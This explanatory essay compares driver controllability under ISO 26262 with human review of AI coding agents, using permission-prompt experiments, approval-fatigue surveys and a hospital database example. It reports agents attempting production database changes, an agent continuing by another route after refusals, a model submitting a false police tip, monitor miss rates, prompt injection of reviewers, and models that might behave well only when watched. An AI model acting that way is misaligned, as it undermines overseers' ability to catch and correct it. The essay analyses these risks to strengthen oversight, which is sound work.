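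The BMW drivers could react well without understanding the system. Even those who misunderstood it all grabbed the wheel when the car drifted. In interviews afterwards, 8 of the 18 said that the system, rather than the driver, was responsible for the driving, and 4 believed it would always warn them early if they had to intervene.

### Why the results differ

The Volvo and BMW results are compatible because the failures were different. Drivers can easily see and feel a car drifting sideways, and steering back is a practiced response. In the Volvo experiment, the car kept driving as it had for the past half hour, and the only sign of danger was an object getting closer. At first that looks the same whether or not the car is about to avoid the object, so a driver who expects the car to act has a reason to wait.

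The time available doesn't fully explain the difference. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds once the object came fully into view, while the slowest BMW driver needed less than one and a half. Most of the Volvo drivers avoided the object, but the others waited too long or never realized they had to act.

Engineers therefore can't give "the Level 2 driver" a single controllability class. A driver may be a good safeguard against a steering fault but a poor one against a missed obstacle, even on the same trip. Neither experiment tested people who were looking at a phone, so both probably show drivers at close to their best. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, even drivers who were watching responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision with the automation on than when driving manually.

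### What driver monitoring can detect

Carmakers try to keep drivers engaged by monitoring their hands and eyes. Some cars detect hands through small twisting forces on the steering wheel, and others through touch sensors in the rim. A camera facing the driver estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.

A force sensor can miss hands resting still, so drivers learn to nudge the wheel. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or on a phone call, until the system beeped and switched itself off. Another sometimes switched Tesla's Autopilot off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. A person can also nudge the wheel without noticing what is on the road, which is close to Bainbridge's point about logs.

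Cameras are better, but they vary in what they can detect. Euro NCAP (2024), the European car safety rating program, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which drivers turn their heads away from the road, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a driver's glance down at a phone if the head stays still.

The main international rules for Level 2 are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) calls these systems driver control assistance systems. The car must monitor both hands and eyes. Under the original text, it must ask for hands on the wheel after 5 seconds without them, or after as long as 10 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. For eyes, the latest permitted times are:

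| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the warning, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over at once |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

A car traveling at 130 km/h covers about 180 meters in 5 seconds and 650 meters in 18. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, so the figure doesn't apply directly to automated driving. But even with a five-second limit, a driver could miss an entire event like the one in the Volvo experiment.

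Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the road in the final seconds, so driver monitoring would not have flagged them at that point. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". It also warns that better systems encourage drivers to trust them more and supervise them less.

In addition to driver monitoring, the regulation requires manufacturers to keep the car controllable when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off, and to allow for the driver's reaction time. They can do this by limiting how hard the system may steer. Such limits help with steering faults but don't help when the car fails to detect an obstacle.

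Regulators are now considering whether to allow more hands-free driving. A proposal from April 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) covers maneuvers that the system starts by itself away from highways. When a UN working group discussed earlier drafts, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the wider permissions would bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On the evidence above, hands-free driving may do little harm when the danger is a stationary object. Harm is more likely after a sudden steering fault, because hands already on the wheel save time.

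### Recent crashes in the United States

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Comma.ai, which sells a windshield device that can steer, accelerate and brake many ordinary cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency listed five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 others. In February, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an unoccupied police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two of the Toyota's rear passengers. The Toyota was apparently running a modified version of Comma's software, according to *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch.

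A stopped vehicle in the lane is the same kind of hazard as in the Volvo experiment, and Comma's device also uses a camera to check for distraction. Nothing published so far establishes that these drivers were watching and waiting for the car to brake. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device with its power on was not necessarily controlling the car.

In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary. Some reports,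 such as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, call the system Autopilot, but it was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system.

Controllability depends on the driver's ability to override the car, but in this crash the override itself appears to have been the danger. The pedal data don't record why the driver pressed the accelerator, so the crash is not evidence of complacency.

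NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and other poor visibility bears more directly on supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covering about 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA suspects that the system may not detect when its view of the road has become too poor, and so may not warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA counted nine incidents in the preliminary stage, one of them fatal. If its suspicion is right, drivers who count on an early warning, as four of the 18 in the BMW study did, may not get one when they most need it.

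### When driver and car understand the situation differently

In the Volvo experiment, some drivers did not steer around the object because they thought the car would avoid it, which it was not going to do. Nothing in the car had broken. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) addresses hazards of this kind. In its model, the driver and the automation share control of the car, so a hazard can arise when the driver's understanding of the situation differs from the automation's representation of it.

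The same approach fits several situations already described:

| What the driver believes | What is true of the car | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The car will avoid the obstacle | It has not detected the obstacle | Neither brakes nor steers |
| Lane centering is on | It has switched itself off | Nobody is steering |
| The car will warn of poor visibility | It has not detected poor visibility | The driver takes over too late or not at all |
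| The car is controlling its speed | The driver's foot has overridden it | The car speeds up unexpectedly |

In these cases, the driver's mistaken belief helps cause the hazard and also makes the driver less likely to correct it. An engineer therefore can't rate the hazard as if an independent, well-informed driver were ready to intervene. The engineer first has to identify what cue would let the driver notice the mistake, and how long before the crash it would appear. In the BMW study the cue was the car's sideways movement, while the Volvo drivers had only the sight of the approaching object.

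## Using controllability as a model for human oversight of AI

Companies that deploy AI agents often rely on people much as carmakers do. Agents are AI systems that take actions themselves, such as running commands on a computer, and many ask a person for approval before doing something risky. The argument for this arrangement, borrowed from ISO 26262, is that weaker technical safeguards are tolerable because a person can notice a dangerous AI error and stop it in time.

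The argument claims that the person will stop the error and that this justifies doing less elsewhere. European law relies only on the first claim. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The overseer adds to those safeguards. A company that leaves out a safeguard because someone approves each action is also making the second claim, as carmakers do under ISO 26262.

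### What "controllability" means for AI

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must show its state to the controller and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another machine.

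Controllability in the ISO/IEC sense is a property of the machine, whereas in ISO 26262 it depends on what people would manage to do. An agent with a clear display and a working stop button is controllable in the first sense even if its supervisor is asleep. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", which seems right.

Researchers who study oversight come closer to the ISO 26262 meaning of controllability. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work. Overseers need to understand the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to change what it does, be in command of their own actions (not exhausted or under threat), and want to do the job properly. A stop button meets only the second condition. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.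 They distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person must spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. Handover resembles Level 3 driving, and error detection resembles Level 2.

The related idea of "meaningful human control" requires that people keep enough influence over an autonomous system for its actions to follow human intentions and for someone to be accountable. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 experts, who agreed that expecting a Level 3 driver to intervene when necessary is unrealistic and potentially dangerous.

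In control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, a system is "controllable" if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Whether people could control a far more capable AI at all is a separate question. The borrowed argument is narrower than both and concerns only whether people would stop a system that they can stop. None of these works applies the classes C0 to C3 to AI, so the ratings below are only illustrative.

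### Rating a coding agent

Suppose a hospital's software team uses a coding agent that can access the live database of patients' medication. While clearing out old test records, the agent mistakenly prepares a command that would delete the real ones. ISO 26262 measures severity in injuries, and wrong doses could kill, so the severity is S3. The agent has access to the database in every working session, so the exposure is E4. The mistake is plausible, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a past incident inside the company in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database.

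The remaining rating, controllability, depends on the reviewer. One reviewer might read every command and check which database it will affect. If about 99% of reviewers working this way would refuse the deletion, controllability is C1 and the agent's safeguards need ASIL B. Another reviewer might have approved hundreds of harmless commands this week and approve this one too. If fewer than 90% of reviewers in that position would refuse it, controllability is C3 and the safeguards need ASIL D.

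### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct measurement of how often people refuse a dangerous command when overseeing an AI agent. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

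Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the result can be compared directly with the 90% that C2 requires. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces manual approval, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own database would presumably do better, but they would have to succeed more than six times as often as the testers to reach C2.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which may be more informative. Plans may need changing more often, but people may also review more carefully when they are given something they can judge.

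Careful people do not always review actions closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Unreviewed approvals were more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%). Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more of them than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

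Some users have stopped approving actions one by one. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, according to The Decoder. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving to monitoring, which is closer to what a Level 2 driver does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

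Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for manual approval, uses a second AI model to check actions and block risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, which would fall just short of C2. Adding the human reviewers would hardly have helped, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the two had failed independently, the reviewers would have caught about 16, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%, just above the C2 threshold. The actual combined rate was 89.6%, so an engineer who multiplied the two miss rates together would wrongly rate the combination as C2.

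In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The hospital database is high-stakes infrastructure, so the hospital would need reviewers much more careful than the testers.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

Reviewers can at least refuse a command that they are shown. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website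 received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as October 7, 81 days later. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The harm was small because the website's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, not because of human oversight of Claude. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment, but people can't correct an error they haven't noticed. Unlike a driver who misses an obstacle and finds out within seconds, an overseer may never learn of a missed AI error.

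This also makes the record of AI incidents hard to interpret. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report harm they don't know about.

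### How far the comparison with drivers holds

ISO 26262 can assume a driver with standard training because the law requires a license, but nobody needs a license to supervise an AI agent. An Anthropic study of about 235,000 Claude Code users examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Some people without that experience could not judge a deletion command, however long they looked at it. An employer can replace the license requirement by letting only trained staff approve certain actions, but a company selling to the public mostly cannot.

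A driver can see and feel a car drifting out of its lane, but a person reviewing an AI agent's actions usually sees only a single line of code, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in its review of approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary command to build a program, where one of the program's components is malicious and secretly reads the user's login key. The prompt doesn't show this, so even an attentive reviewer would approve the command.

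The reviewer could ask the agent to point out any dangers, but an agent focused on its task may leave them out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models descriptions of chest scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening second finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases. These were older models, and some newer ones may do better. In a smaller test, a separate model that was asked an open-ended question reported every finding the others had omitted, which suggests that warnings should come from something other than the agent doing the work.

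**A known time budget.** An agent that waits for approval gives the reviewer as much time as they want, which is far better than the few seconds a driver gets. Once the reviewer approves a deletion, it may finish before anyone can react. If the agent runs without approvals, the time budget for intervening can run out before anyone notices it has started.

A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count uncertain states as unsafe. An AI agent that pauses before running a command is normally safe by this definition, but one that stops halfway through moving patient records may not be. Stopping also can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

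After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. This resembles a Level 3 takeover request and has the same weakness, because a person who has not been following the work must take charge just as it is going wrong. If no user is present, auto mode ends the process, which resembles a car bringing itself to a stop.

Unlike a broken sensor, an AI agent might behave differently when no one is watching, or look for another way to cause the same harm. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The person could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous attempts, and the agent makes five attempts that the reviewer judges independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A controllability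 rating like C2 covers a single event, so it does not account for repeated attempts.

Attackers can also exploit the reviewer, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Ditz and colleagues argue that oversight arrangements give attackers a new target. An agent's explanations can mislead the reviewer too. Anthropic withholds them from its automated check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision, but human reviewers commonly read them.

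The hardest case would be a model that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic reports no cases in practice of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If a model did, testing its reviewers would reveal little about the situations that matter, and the controllability classes do not account for this. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

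### What overseers have that drivers lack

Some differences favor AI oversight. Car designers can do little about severity and exposure, but the hospital can reduce both. It could limit exposure by giving the agent a copy of the database and rarely allowing access to the live one. It could also keep backups that staff have practiced restoring within minutes, which would reduce the severity of a deletion to light injuries at worst.

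| Arrangement | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads every command | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Reviewer approves by habit | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Approval by habit, tested backups | S1 | E4 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Approval by habit, live access very rare | S3 | E1 | C3 | ASIL A |

On these assumptions, restricting access does more than finding a nearly perfect reviewer, and good backups do as much.

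Reversible actions also give people time. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can then review what changed instead of guessing what a command will do. The agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer decisions from the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. It can't undo everything, such as the theft of a password. In the public reports where the researchers could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40% of it was at least partly unrecoverable.

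Overseers of AI may have hours to respond, better tools than drivers have, and colleagues to help. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which one person checks individual outputs while others study the system's behavior over days or weeks, and retrain or restrict it if necessary. The slower layers could find a pattern that no single reviewer would see. But they mostly prevent later accidents, so they shouldn't be counted as a safeguard against the first deletion. They also need records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

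### What carries over

A company should rely on a reviewer only after testing similar people under the conditions in which they will work. It could follow Anthropic's experiment, which changed the text of a prompt and recorded the answer without running anything dangerous. A company could do this during its employees' normal work, whereas a carmaker could not reasonably put unexpected obstacles in front of its customers on the motorway. By the calculation used for drivers, a test in which all 29 reviewers refused the command would support a 90% success rate. Some reviewers should be tested late in a long session, when Anthropic's testers did worst. Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures is weaker here because making reviewers a little more distrustful might help.

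The company should also analyze the inattentive case, as Becker and colleagues did for Level 2, and use the resulting rating unless the design keeps reviewers engaged. Inattention may be normal when people oversee agents. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards.

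Without such evidence, the cautious assumption is C3, meaning that no person will prevent the harm. The company can still keep a reviewer, who may catch some problems, but its other safeguards have to be strong enough without one.

Earlier decisions may also depend on a person who no longer does the work, as with the old car ratings that Koopman, Kane and Black examined. Coding agents usually run with their user's permissions, and the hospital may have let an administrator delete records because it trusted that person's judgment. The agent can then delete records too, even though it hasn't earned that trust, so the hospital needs to review what the account allows before the agent starts work.
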